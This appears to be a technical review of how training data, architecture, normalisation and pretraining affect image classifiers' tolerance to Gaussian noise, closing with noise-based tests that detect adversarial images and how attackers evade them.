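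Increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 to 12.8 million images reduced error rates by similar proportions on clean and corrupted images. The reductions were 21% on both for the wide ResNet-101, 14% and 13% for the ResNet-50, and 37% and 41% for the transformer. Most of the improvement on corrupted images is therefore what one would expect if larger pretraining sets improved classification in general and reduced both error rates in proportion. The transformer's error fell clearly further on corrupted images (53%) than on clean ones (45%) only at 300 million images.

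The three pretraining sets differ in number, variety, labels and probably in how many poor-quality images they contain, so this comparison can't separate the three explanations. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also used ready-made networks, whose training length may have differed. Because Gaussian noise contributes only a nineteenth of the average, the average could rise considerably without any change in tolerance to Gaussian noise. Testing matched pairs of downloadable models on Gaussian noise alone can at least show whether that tolerance changes.

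Adversarial tests also show that accuracy on corrupted images can rise while the distance to the decision boundary shrinks. The tests used PGD to shift each colour value by at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. A medium-sized vision transformer still classified 14.3% of the attacked images correctly after pretraining on 1.3 million images, 10.3% after 12.8 million and 5.4% after 300 million. Over the same range, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 52.2% to 67.7%. The large transformer became somewhat more resistant, with its accuracy on attacked images rising from 13.0% to 19.7%. These figures come from 1,000 images and an attack of only eight steps, which may miss some errors.

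*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) also reports that pretraining on ImageNet-21k significantly improved the robustness of both convolutional networks and transformers to naturally altered images. The study also tested self-supervised methods such as MAE, in which a network learns without using labels by filling in hidden parts of images. MAE significantly improved a transformer's robustness, though less than pretraining on ImageNet-21k did. Changing what a network has to learn can therefore bring some of the benefit that people credit to larger datasets. Here too, the robustness results cover much more than noise.

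### More images at 32×32 pixels

Experiments on small images remove the influence of resolution. The most informative one is in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), which added 500,000 images to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that was also the source of CIFAR-10. One classifier selected 50,000 likely examples of each class, and a second, trained only on CIFAR-10, labeled them. Because the new images have the same source and ten classes as CIFAR-10, the experiment mainly tests the effect of the number of training images.

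Carmon and colleagues used stability training, with the same kind of consistency penalty that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis used and noise of σ = 0.25. At test time, they took a majority vote over the network's predictions for many noisy copies of each image, as Cohen and colleagues had done. The vote was correct for 77.9% of test images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and for 80.7% when it was also trained on the extra images.

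They also report a stricter measure, certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a theorem guarantees that no change up to a given length can alter the vote. The guaranteed length is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. This is the half-space formula, so certified accuracy can also be read as a result about noise. At σ = 0.25, a length of 0.435 requires p to be at least Φ(1.74), or about 96%. The share of test images that met this requirement rose from 58.6% to 63.8%.

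Adding more images at a fixed resolution improved noise tolerance, but only slightly. In Cohen and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by 11 points between σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. At that rate, a gain of 2.8 points offsets an increase in σ from 0.25 to about 0.31. Eleven times as many images therefore let a network that already trained on noise tolerate roughly a quarter more of it. Using 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of 500,000, so the returns were diminishing, although Carmon and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the training equally well for each size.

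Longer training doesn't explain the gain. The network trained on extra images took eight times as many training steps, but training the CIFAR-10 network two or four times as long didn't improve it.

The training objective had a larger effect than the extra images. On a 110-layer ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, replacing ordinary noise augmentation with stability training raised certified accuracy at length 0.5 by 13 points. An image counts as certified at this length only if the network labels about 98% of its noisy copies correctly. The majority vote became about 3 points less accurate, so stability training made the network's answers steadier but somewhat less often right.

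Carmon and colleagues ran the same comparison on SVHN, the house-number dataset, which has 73,000 main training images and 531,000 extra ones that are easier to read. The extra images show the same ten digits in the same kind of photograph, so they too mainly increase the number of images rather than their variety. The table converts each certified length into the share of noisy copies that must get the right label at σ = 0.25.

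| Share of noisy copies required | 73,000 images | Extra images, labels guessed | Extra images, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than half | 90.1% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 81% | 80.2% | 84.5% | 84.9% |
| 96% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| 99% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |

The gain was 3 to 5 points, similar to the gain on CIFAR-10. Labels predicted by another network worked nearly as well as true ones, so the benefit came from the images themselves.

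Carmon and colleagues also tried strong augmentation in place of new images, but Cutout and AutoAugment left the certified accuracy of their noise-trained network essentially unchanged. AutoAugment makes networks that were never trained on noise more tolerant of it, so its benefit may overlap with that of noise training.

### Why more images need not mean more noise tolerance

Carmon and colleagues build on earlier work by Schmidt and others to give a theoretical basis for the idea that robustness requires more data. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An image with d coordinates is yμ plus random variation, where μ is a fixed pattern of length √d. The variation in each coordinate is Gaussian with variance s² = √(n₀d), which is large enough to hide the pattern in any single coordinate, so a classifier has to combine many coordinates to find it.

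About n₀ labelled images are enough to learn a classifier that is right at least two thirds of the time. If an attacker can shift each of an image's d coordinates by up to ε, the number needed grows by a factor of order ε²√(d/n₀), which is large when d is much larger than n₀. More images are needed because a classifier learned from few images gives some weight to coordinates that were estimated wrongly, and an attacker can exploit all of them together. Carmon and colleagues prove that the additional images don't need labels.

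In this model, tolerating Gaussian noise does not require the extra training data that resisting attackers does. Adding noise with standard deviation ε raises the variance of each coordinate from s² to s² + ε². The model assumes that ε is below 0.5 and that s² is at least √d, or 55 for an image of CIFAR-10's size, so the variance grows by less than half a percent. A classifier that works on clean images therefore works almost as well on noisy ones. Real images are far more complex than this model, but the theory gives a reason to collect more images to defend against attackers and no reason to expect that random noise requires them.

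### More varied images at 32×32 pixels

Carmon and colleagues also replaced varying shares of their 500,000 selected images with random ones from 80 Million Tiny Images, most of which don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Stability training still benefited from the additional images when half of them were relevant. When only a fifth or none were relevant, certified accuracy fell below that of the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

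The labels make it unclear whether this result is evidence against variety. The labelling classifier had to assign every random image to one of ten classes, so it might label a photograph of a teapot as a ship. The harm may come from these nonsensical labels rather than from the wider range of content.

Pretraining avoids that problem because the varied images keep their own labels. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) shrank all of ImageNet to 32×32 pixels, pretrained a Wide ResNet on it and fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training in both stages and tested the network against adversarial attacks, not Gaussian noise. Pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 57.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 87%.

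They then removed the 153 ImageNet classes most closely related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the pretraining with a smaller network. Accuracy under attack fell by only 1.04 points, so images of unrelated objects were almost as useful as images of animals and vehicles. This suggests that varied images can help with a narrow task. However, ImageNet also has 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and the number of images could account for much of the gain.

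Hendrycks and colleagues found no substantial robustness when they left adversarial examples out of the pretraining. When Carmon and colleagues trained on their 550,000 images without noise or attacks, clean accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.4%, but accuracy under attack was zero. Ordinary training on more images, or on more varied ones, didn't move the decision boundary far enough to resist these attacks.

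Neither group reports how its plainly trained network coped with Gaussian noise. That would be the most direct test of Yu and colleagues' claim, since their VGG-19 hadn't trained on noise either. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) describes a way to raise certified accuracy that applies noise and adversarial attacks during both pretraining on 32×32 ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, so it can't show what varied clean images would do on their own.

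In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020), researchers added Gaussian noise at four levels to SVHN's extra images and used them as unlabelled training data. The noisy images improved accuracy under attack, but less than clean ones did, and the benefit shrank as the noise made them less like the originals. In a separate test with stability training at σ = 0.25, adding extra images with noise of σ = 0.15 gave higher certified accuracy than using the original training set alone. These results don't rule out the exposure explanation, which concerns networks whose training would otherwise contain no noise.

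### Training with almost unlimited images

Natural photographs with reliable labels are hard to collect in unlimited numbers. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore used a program to generate 60×60-pixel drawings of curves and compute the correct label for each, then trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether a curve crosses itself. They could train on 66 million drawings without repeating one, so the gap between training and test accuracy under noise that Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 cannot arise.

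With ordinary training, accuracy on clean drawings was 89.35% with about 33,000 training drawings, 97.95% with about 2 million and 98.75% with 66 million. These figures show how much data the clean task needs, but Kindermans and Staats didn't vary the number of drawings when they trained with noise augmentation, so their results don't show how much data that requires.

Training on 66 million clean drawings, a practically endless supply, did not protect the network from attack. Deliberate changes of length 0.15, which are very hard to see, cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. When Kindermans and Staats trained with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 instead, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

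As a rough estimate from the half-space formula, an image with an error at distance 0.15 would reach a 1% error rate at σ = 0.064, so the ordinary network's noise tolerance should be no higher than that for most drawings. This is still six times Yu and colleagues' limit for CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary network was fragile under random noise. After noise training, about 93% of the drawings resisted the attack at distance 0.15. An image whose nearest error is at that distance would have a 3% error rate at σ = 0.08.

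Training with noise protected accuracy on these drawings far better than on the photographs in Ford and colleagues' experiments. Kindermans and Staats cite the amount of training data, several times that in ImageNet, and ImageNet's ambiguous labels as reasons for the difference. The task may also matter, because whether a line crosses itself doesn't depend on texture, so noise hides less of the information the network needs.

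They also doubled the width and height of the drawings. After noise training, accuracy under changes of length 0.15 was 96.50%. They argue that an attacker should be allowed changes twice as long because the image has four times as many pixels. At length 0.30, accuracy fell to 88.52%, and they conclude that larger images may need even more data. However, for noise at a fixed σ, the half-space formula depends on absolute distance, not the number of pixels, so the larger drawings did better by that standard.

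Kindermans and Staats generated curves in two ways, one of which appears to produce more varied and complex shapes. They trained a separate network on each kind, with 66 million drawings per network. The network trained on the more varied curves scored 98.75% on its own kind and 98.72% on the other. The network trained on the simpler curves scored 98.95% on its own kind and 97.59% on the other. With equal numbers of training images, variety helped a network handle unfamiliar curves by little more than a percentage point, and the experiment did not test noisy images.

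### Do web images already contain the noise?

The largest current training sets come from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that networks trained on these sets may do well on ImageNet-C because the training images already include its corruptions. If so, their noise tolerance comes from training on similar images, and ImageNet-C no longer tests how well they handle corruptions that were absent from training.

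The LAION-C paper offers three pieces of evidence. A search for the names of the corruptions and related terms easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images. The paper also introduces a benchmark, LAION-C, made of six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, such as covering a picture with geometric shapes or rebuilding it from tiles of other pictures. The scores of 58 models had levelled off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but were lower and more spread out on LAION-C.

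The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network computes numbers, called features, that describe each image, and FID compares the average and spread of these features between two sets of images. The FID from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

This evidence makes it plausible that exposure to noisy images causes the tolerance, but doesn't establish it. A keyword search confirms that LAION-400M contains noisy images, but doesn't measure how common they are or how strong the noise is. The difference in difficulty is also partly a design choice, because Li and colleagues set the hardest level of each distortion to reduce either people or a vision transformer to guessing.

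Another weakness of the distance measure is that its features came from CLIP, which itself learned from a huge number of web images. If CLIP tolerates noise for any reason, it will give a noisy image nearly the same features as the clean one, and the noisy images will land close to ordinary web images. A small distance would then be a result of noise tolerance, not evidence about its cause. The scores also combine all of ImageNet-C's corruptions, and part of each distance must come from what the pictures show. Measuring the distance from LAION to clean ImageNet images would help to separate that part.

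Their own benchmark, LAION-C, also gives some reason to doubt that models need exposure to a distortion in training to tolerate it. Its distortions were chosen to be absent from training data, yet the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Large models can evidently handle some distortions they haven't been trained on, and noise might be one of them.

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues got most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 with only a small share of noisy training images, which supports exposure to noisy images as an explanation. But even 5% of LAION-400M would be 20 million images, and a keyword search can't show whether the web supplies close to that many noisy ones.

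Shrinking photographs for training also removes much of the camera noise, because it averages neighbouring pixels. Independent noise of σ = 0.02 in a photograph 448 pixels wide falls to 0.01 at 224 pixels and to about 0.0014 at 32. A network trained at 224 pixels would rarely see noise as strong as σ = 0.1 unless someone added it on purpose or the original picture was small.

By the same arithmetic, exposure to noise in training could explain the gap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If both datasets started from equally noisy photographs, CIFAR-10's images would retain only a seventh as much noise as ImageNet's. But averaging also lets a classifier for the larger images tolerate seven times as much noise, so comparing the two datasets can't separate the effect of exposure from that of resolution. Removing the noisy images from a large training set and retraining the same network at the same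 resolution could separate them.

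## Comparisons of existing pretrained models

Anyone can download hundreds of trained image classifiers and test them on the same noisy images. This takes far less computation than training new networks, and it shows how much noise tolerance varies among models that people use and which features tend to go with it. It gives weaker evidence about causes, because models with different training data usually differ in other ways too. For example, a developer who trains on more images often also builds a larger network and changes the augmentation. Comparing pairs of models that share a design and a training recipe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

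### How much the models differ

The largest comparison comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a popular software library. For the ImageNet tests they drew σ between 0.2 and 0.44, roughly the strength of the two highest severities in ImageNet-C. (Their weaker range, 0.1 to 0.22, applies only to the smaller datasets they also used.)

Models with similar accuracy on clean pictures can differ greatly under noise this strong. One very small vision transformer scored 78.4% on clean pictures and 30.5% on noisy ones, while a larger one scored 78.8% and 59.7%. The gaps between ranks were also wider under noise, where 31 points separated 208th place from 949th, compared with 6 points between 203rd and 893rd on clean pictures.

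Kim and colleagues measured robustness by how many places a model gained or lost in the ranking once they added noise. They justify this with a simple approximation. Suppose that model i's accuracy starts at pᵢ and falls by ρᵢ for each unit of noise strength τ. If model i starts below model j but loses accuracy more slowly, it overtakes j at

τ = (pⱼ − pᵢ) / (ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

The number of places gained is then the number of models that i overtakes, minus the number that overtake i.

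Rank difference is biased against models near the top, which have few others to overtake. One large transformer lost 9 points of accuracy and rose 86 places, from 141st to 55th. A smaller one lost 16 points and rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th. By rank difference the second model is more robust, although it lost almost twice as much accuracy and ended up 18 points behind. The measure also depends on which models timm includes. Kim and colleagues recommend using it only to compare pairs of models, but this bias affects any pair whose clean accuracies differ.

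The share of clean accuracy that a model keeps under noise avoids these problems, and their published figures are enough to calculate it.

### Pretraining on more images

Vision transformers provide the best matched pairs for testing the effect of training data, with one model in each pair trained on ImageNet alone and the other trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k. In the table, S and B stand for a small and a medium-sized ("base") network, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides each image into. Each entry gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy under noise and the share of clean accuracy kept.

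| Network | Picture width | Ordinary ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k first |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/16 | 224 | 78.8% → 59.2% (75%) | 81.4% → 62.4% (77%) |
| S/16 | 384 | 81.1% → 56.6% (70%) | 83.8% → 62.3% (74%) |
| B/16 | 224 | 79.2% → 62.2% (79%) | 84.5% → 71.2% (84%) |
| B/16 | 384 | 81.1% → 60.2% (74%) | 86.0% → 70.9% (82%) |
| B/32 | 224 | 74.9% → 58.4% (78%) | 80.7% → 65.3% (81%) |
| B/32 | 384 | 78.8% → 59.7% (76%) | 83.4% → 63.7% (76%) |

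Pretraining on the larger set, ImageNet-21k, raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 3 to 11 points. The share of clean accuracy kept under noise also rose in every pair, though only slightly in the last. Yu and colleagues' explanation predicts this. But ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images as the smaller set and twenty times as many classes, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of more images and more variety.

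These comparisons also do not show a benefit specific to noise. For the B/16 network at 224 pixels, pretraining cut errors on clean pictures by 26% and errors on noisy ones by 24%. In five of the six pairs, errors under noise shrank by a smaller proportion than errors on clean pictures. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found much the same pattern for mixed corruptions, with larger pretraining sets mostly producing classifiers that were better in general.

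Network size mattered more than the data. Among transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images, the tiny version kept 53% of its accuracy, the small one 77%, the base one 84% and the large one 89%. Kim and colleagues conclude that model size mattered much less than patch size and resolution, but they measured tolerance by how many places a model gained in a ranking. Large models start near the top, so they have few places to gain even when they tolerate noise well.

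### Patch size and picture size

Kim and colleagues report four patterns, two of which concern the input. They found that transformers with larger patches rose further in the rankings under noise, as did those that take smaller images.

Kim and colleagues argue that patch size matters because a larger first filter averages more pixels, so doubling its width halves the noise. Their proof covers any filter that is smooth enough, but they checked the smoothness condition on idealised averaging filters, not on the filters of trained networks, many of which may respond to edges and other fine detail.

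Among the transformers, however, the network with smaller patches classified more of the noisy pictures correctly in every matched comparison. For the base network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accuracy under noise was 73.5% with 8-pixel patches, 71.2% with 16-pixel patches and 65.3% with 32-pixel patches. These versions kept 86%, 84% and 81% of their noise-free accuracy, respectively. Kim and colleagues recommend the version with 32-pixel patches as an example of a noise-resistant design, although the version with 16-pixel patches was 6 points more accurate under the same noise.

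Their controlled experiments are better evidence that large filters help. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five smaller datasets (pets, aircraft, birds, cars and general objects), changing only the width of the first filters. Accuracy on noisy pictures rose as the filters got wider. Wider filters may make convolutional networks more tolerant of noise without doing the same for transformers.

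Kim and colleagues' results include twelve pairs of supervised transformers that differ only in image size, usually 224 versus 384 pixels. In every pair, the network for larger images kept a smaller share of its accuracy under noise, although in one pair the difference was negligible. Larger images mainly raised clean accuracy, by 0.7 to 4.5 points, while accuracy under noise changed little in most pairs. This seems to conflict with the argument that averaging neighbouring pixels lets a classifier for larger images tolerate more noise.

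The interpretation of this result depends on whether Kim and colleagues added the noise before or after resizing the images, which they don't state. If they added it afterwards, both networks received equally strong noise at each pixel. The network for 384-pixel images could then in principle have tolerated 384/224 ≈ 1.7 times as much noise, but it showed no such advantage.

If the noise was added to the original photograph, shrinking the photograph to 224 pixels averaged away more of it than shrinking to 384 did. The 224-pixel network would then have received noise only about 0.6 times as strong. Similar accuracies would mean that the 384-pixel network tolerated about 1.7 times as much noise at its input, as the averaging argument predicts. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, noise is also added before smoothing and shrinking. The same measurements therefore support opposite conclusions about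 whether trained networks average out noise, depending on whether the noise was added before or after shrinking. Neither conclusion contradicts the argument about what a classifier could do.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a large model, one for 224-pixel pictures and one for 336-pixel pictures, in six applications from satellite images to medical scans. In all six, the 336-pixel version made fewer errors on altered pictures and changed its predictions less often. This counts against a general rule that smaller inputs make a model more robust, but it doesn't isolate noise tolerance, because Gaussian noise was only one of many alterations, along with blur, rotation and changes of brightness.

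### One layer can change the result

The third pattern comes from controlled experiments, so it is better evidence about cause. Convolutional networks shrink their internal maps by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with one value. Max pooling takes the largest value, and average pooling takes the mean.

Suppose a window holds four equal values, each with independent noise of variance σ². Their mean is correct on average, and its error has variance σ²/4. The largest of the four is too high by 1.03σ on average, because taking the maximum favors values that noise has pushed up. Its mean squared error is 1.55σ², about six times that of the mean. If one value is far above the others, max pooling returns that value with its noise, and the mean squared error is σ².

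Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in the first layers of a ResNet-50 and trained both versions the same way on each of five datasets. Average pooling improved accuracy under noise on all five, by under 1 point on birds and up to 16 points on aircraft (from 27% to 43%). In a variant called ResNet-50-D, the same change affected clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

The number of filters in the first layers could matter even more. Kim and colleagues tested two ResNet variants that, by their description, differ only in that one has twice as many filters there. On noisy aircraft pictures, the narrower network scored 26% and the wider one under 6%. They attribute the differences among their ResNet variants mainly to pooling and don't discuss this pair. Networks trained on the same images with the same augmentation can evidently differ greatly in noise tolerance.

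### Why CLIP models did worse

The fourth pattern is that CLIP models tolerated noise less well than supervised transformers, which learned from labelled pictures. CLIP models learn to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs from the web, and later versions learned from about 2 billion pairs in the LAION collection. Their results suggest that varied training images are not enough to make a network tolerant of noise.

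The table shows B/16 networks for 224-pixel images, each either trained only on ordinary ImageNet or fine-tuned on it last. AugReg and AugReg2 are training recipes that combine augmentation with regularisation. ImageNet-12k is a subset of the full ImageNet with about 12,000 classes.

| Pretraining | Clean | Noisy | Share kept | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond ImageNet, AugReg | 79.2% | 62.2% | 79% | +375 |
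| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 81.8% | 60.9% | 74% | +90 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg | 84.5% | 71.2% | 84% | +65 |
| ImageNet-21k, AugReg2 | 85.1% | 74.5% | 88% | +107 |
| CLIP, OpenAI pairs | 85.3% | 67.1% | 79% | −158 |
| CLIP, LAION pairs | 85.5% | 67.9% | 79% | −143 |
| CLIP, OpenAI pairs, then ImageNet-12k | 85.9% | 70.8% | 82% | −74 |
| CLIP, LAION pairs, then ImageNet-12k | 86.2% | 71.2% | 83% | −75 |

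The CLIP models rank in the middle of the supervised models by the share of accuracy they keep under noise. They drop in rank partly because they start among the top 200 on clean images, but they still do worse when compared at equal clean accuracy. The OpenAI model and the best supervised model were almost equally accurate on clean images, but the OpenAI model was 7 points less accurate under noise, even though it had seen about 30 times as many images in pretraining.

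The training recipe also matters. Three of the supervised networks in the table have the same design and pretraining images, but they kept 74%, 84% and 88% of their accuracy. That range is wider than the effect of ImageNet-21k pretraining in any matched pair. The network with the original recipe did slightly worse under noise than the AugReg network pretrained without ImageNet-21k. This fits the first half of Yu and colleagues' explanation, missing augmentation, better than the second, although the recipes differ in more than augmentation.

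Kim and colleagues attribute CLIP's weakness mainly to normalisation, the rescaling of colour values before the image enters the network. The supervised transformers divide these values by 0.5 and CLIP models divide them by about 0.27, so the same noise is up to 1.91 times as strong in a CLIP network's input as in a supervised transformer's.

However, the picture is scaled up along with the noise, so the noise is no stronger relative to the picture. A network could cancel the difference in scale by learning smaller weights in its first layer. Kim and colleagues prove that the output can change by at most L/s times the length of the noise, where s is the smallest normalisation constant and L is the network's greatest sensitivity to its rescaled input. The factor of 1.91 follows only if L is the same for both networks, and there is no reason to expect that of separately trained networks.

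The better evidence comes from changing the constants. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each network on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, using three sets of constants in turn, and tested it with noise of σ between 0.1 and 0.22. In MAE, a network learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

| Accuracy on noisy pet photographs | Dividing by about 0.27 | Dividing by 0.5 | Dividing by about 0.23 |
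|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, average of six models | 67% | 79% | 60% |
| Supervised, ordinary ImageNet | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| MAE | 73% | 75% | 72% |

All six CLIP models gained 7 to 22 points with a constant of 0.5. When each network used its usual constant, the CLIP models trailed the two supervised ones by 24 points on average. Using 0.5 for every network cut the gap to 11 points. But the supervised networks lost at most 1 point with CLIP's constants, so small constants don't make every network fragile.

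Part of the improvement may come from better fine-tuning. On aircraft, the larger constant raised one CLIP model's clean accuracy from 67% to 79% and also raised its accuracy under noise. The remaining gap also depends on the task. On cars, the best CLIP model with a constant of 0.5 scored 88% under noise, compared with 83% for the supervised network pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's learned weights were the cause by replacing one block of layers at a time with the corresponding block from a supervised network. Accuracy mostly fell or changed little, and they conclude that the weights are not the main cause. The test is weak because blocks from two separately trained networks may not work together.

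### Does more data help once model size is taken into account?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. For each model, the researchers measured the share of correctly classified images that it misclassified after they were altered, and averaged this failure rate over six groups of alterations: colour shifts, two types of geometric mask, changed backgrounds, artistic versions of objects, and the ImageNet-C corruptions.

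Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training images went with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower. Larger training sets tend to go with larger networks, though, and the correlation between the two here was 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both together. With N training images and P parameters (the numbers that a network learns), the fit was

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀ N − 12.53 log₁₀ P.

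When the fit includes model size, ten times as many images lowers the rate by only half a point, while ten times as many parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. These estimates have no margins of error, and we can't tell exactly how much each factor contributes from 36 models that differ in many other ways. But most of the apparent benefit of more data disappears once size is included. Size also mattered more than pretraining data among Kim and colleagues' transformers.

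Zimmerli and colleagues also compare four large CLIP models. They describe the architectures as identical, but their list of models shows small differences. Grouping all six CLIP models of this size by exact architecture gives a cleaner comparison. The failure rates in the table are for ImageNet-C only.

| Design | Training set | Images | Clean accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, QuickGELU | MetaCLIP | 400 million | 72.3% | 28.9% |
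| ViT-L/14, QuickGELU | OpenAI | 400 million | 70.8% | 24.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, full | 2.5 billion | 74.2% | 24.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN | 2 billion | 78.9% | 22.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 1.4 billion | 76.9% | 21.7% |
| EVA02-L/14 | LAION and COYO | 2 billion | 77.4% | 15.4% |

QuickGELU is a variant of the simple function a network applies to its internal values. Within each design, the number of training images doesn't predict which model fails less often. Models trained on the two sets of 400 million images had failure rates 4 points apart, and the model trained on 1.4 billion images failed less often than the one trained on 2.5 billion. How the developers chose the images seems to matter at least as much as how many they used. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the low rate in the last row to combining two sources of images, but that network also has a different design.

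The ImageNet-C rate pools 19 corruptions, so none of these figures isolates Gaussian noise. Koddenbrock and colleagues report that ALIGN, a model trained on over a billion captioned pictures, recognised facial expressions in clean photographs more accurately than CLIP, but fell almost to chance under mild noise. CLIP tolerated the noise much better, despite having less than half as many training pairs. ALIGN processes pictures with a convolutional network and this CLIP model uses a transformer, so the difference could be due to architecture.

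### CLIP and DINOv2 under fainter noise

More recently, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP and DINOv2 in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, using noise close to the level that Yu and colleagues chose for ImageNet. They averaged the results over five evenly spaced values of σ from 0.02 to 0.10. DINOv2 is a family of models from Meta that learned from 142 million pictures without labels or captions.

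| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, noisy | Food photographs, clean | Food photographs, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.6% |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 89.7% |

DINOv2 would lose at most about 5 points on ImageNet at σ = 0.10, the strongest of the five levels, even if its whole loss came from that level. Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 lost at least 26 points at about that strength. Yu and colleagues described predictions as "minimally affected" at σ = 0.1, which was doubtful for the networks of 2019 but is nearly true of DINOv2.

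DINOv2's network has almost four times as many parameters as CLIP's. It also had a final layer trained on the labels of each dataset, while CLIP picked the class name that best matched the picture. The two rows therefore don't show that DINOv2's training is better. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to describe a picture. They scale every embedding to length 1 and find the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all altered versions of a picture. A radius of 0 means that the alterations don't change the scaled embedding.

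By this measure, DINOv2 was more stable under Gaussian noise than a CLIP model of the same size, although it was trained on about a third as many images. Among CLIP models of similar size trained on the same image-text pairs, transformers were more stable than ResNets. Larger DINOv2 models were more stable than smaller ones, while larger CLIP models were generally less stable.

The result for CLIP does not contradict Zimmerli and colleagues' finding that larger models fail less often, because a larger model's embedding can move farther without changing the label if the classes also lie farther apart.

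### People and multimodal models

Zimmerli and colleagues compared how well models and six people sorted pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns into ten easily distinguished classes. With the densest pattern, people were right 93% of the time, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on similar patterns 87%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 26%. Each person saw only 25 pictures at each pattern density, so people's lead over the best models is uncertain. On LAION-C's artificial distortions, the best models had already matched or beaten the best human observers. Neither test measures how people cope with Gaussian noise.

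Multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also err by describing an object wrongly after recognizing it correctly. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) applied Gaussian blur to 100 pictures that two compact multimodal models had both handled correctly. Both models lost 3 points, although one has about 15 times as many parameters as the other. Blur removes fine detail without adding random variation, so a model that tolerates blur may not tolerate noise. Erol also cites MMRobustBench, a test of multimodal models with 14 visual corruptions, in which robustness was only weakly correlated with accuracy.

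## Methods that rely on predictions surviving noise

Some methods add noise to an image and measure how much a network's output changes. Most use this change to detect adversarial examples, and a newer group uses it to detect AI-generated images. These methods need a network whose output on ordinary photographs changes little, or at least predictably.

Methods for detecting adversarial examples rely on natural images being stable under random noise, on how far those images lie from the decision boundary, or on both. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) relies only on stability, while *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that natural images lie relatively far from the boundary. Yu and colleagues assume that natural images are stable under noise and also close to a boundary. Randomized smoothing makes neither assumption, because it measures the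 stability of each image separately.

### Yu and colleagues' two tests

The first test rejects an image as adversarial if Gaussian noise changes its class probabilities by more than a threshold. A simple attack stops soon after it crosses the decision boundary, so noise easily pushes the tampered image back towards its original class.

An attacker who knows about this test can evade it by searching for an image that the network still misclassifies after noise is added. The attacker averages over many random noise patterns at each step, which pushes the image deep into the wrong class. When Yu and colleagues tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the tampered images' scores on the noise test began to overlap with those of the natural images after about 100 steps.

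The second test is meant to catch images that lie too deep inside the wrong class. The detector attacks the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. These deep images need many steps, whereas a natural image should need few because it is close to a boundary. The detector runs the attack twice, once towards a randomly chosen class and once towards any class other than the current one. It rejects the image if either count or the noise score is too high.

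The attacker therefore has to place the image far enough from the decision boundary to withstand noise, but close enough for its label to change quickly. The table shows this conflict for a PGD attack on ImageNet that targets all the tests at once. The thresholds reject 20% of natural images. The attacker's step size is how far the image moves at each step of the search.

| Attacker's step size | Caught by the noise test alone | Caught by steps to a chosen class alone | Caught by the full detector |
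|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59% | 21% | 49% |
| 0.03 | 13% | 65% | 49% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 72% | 61% |

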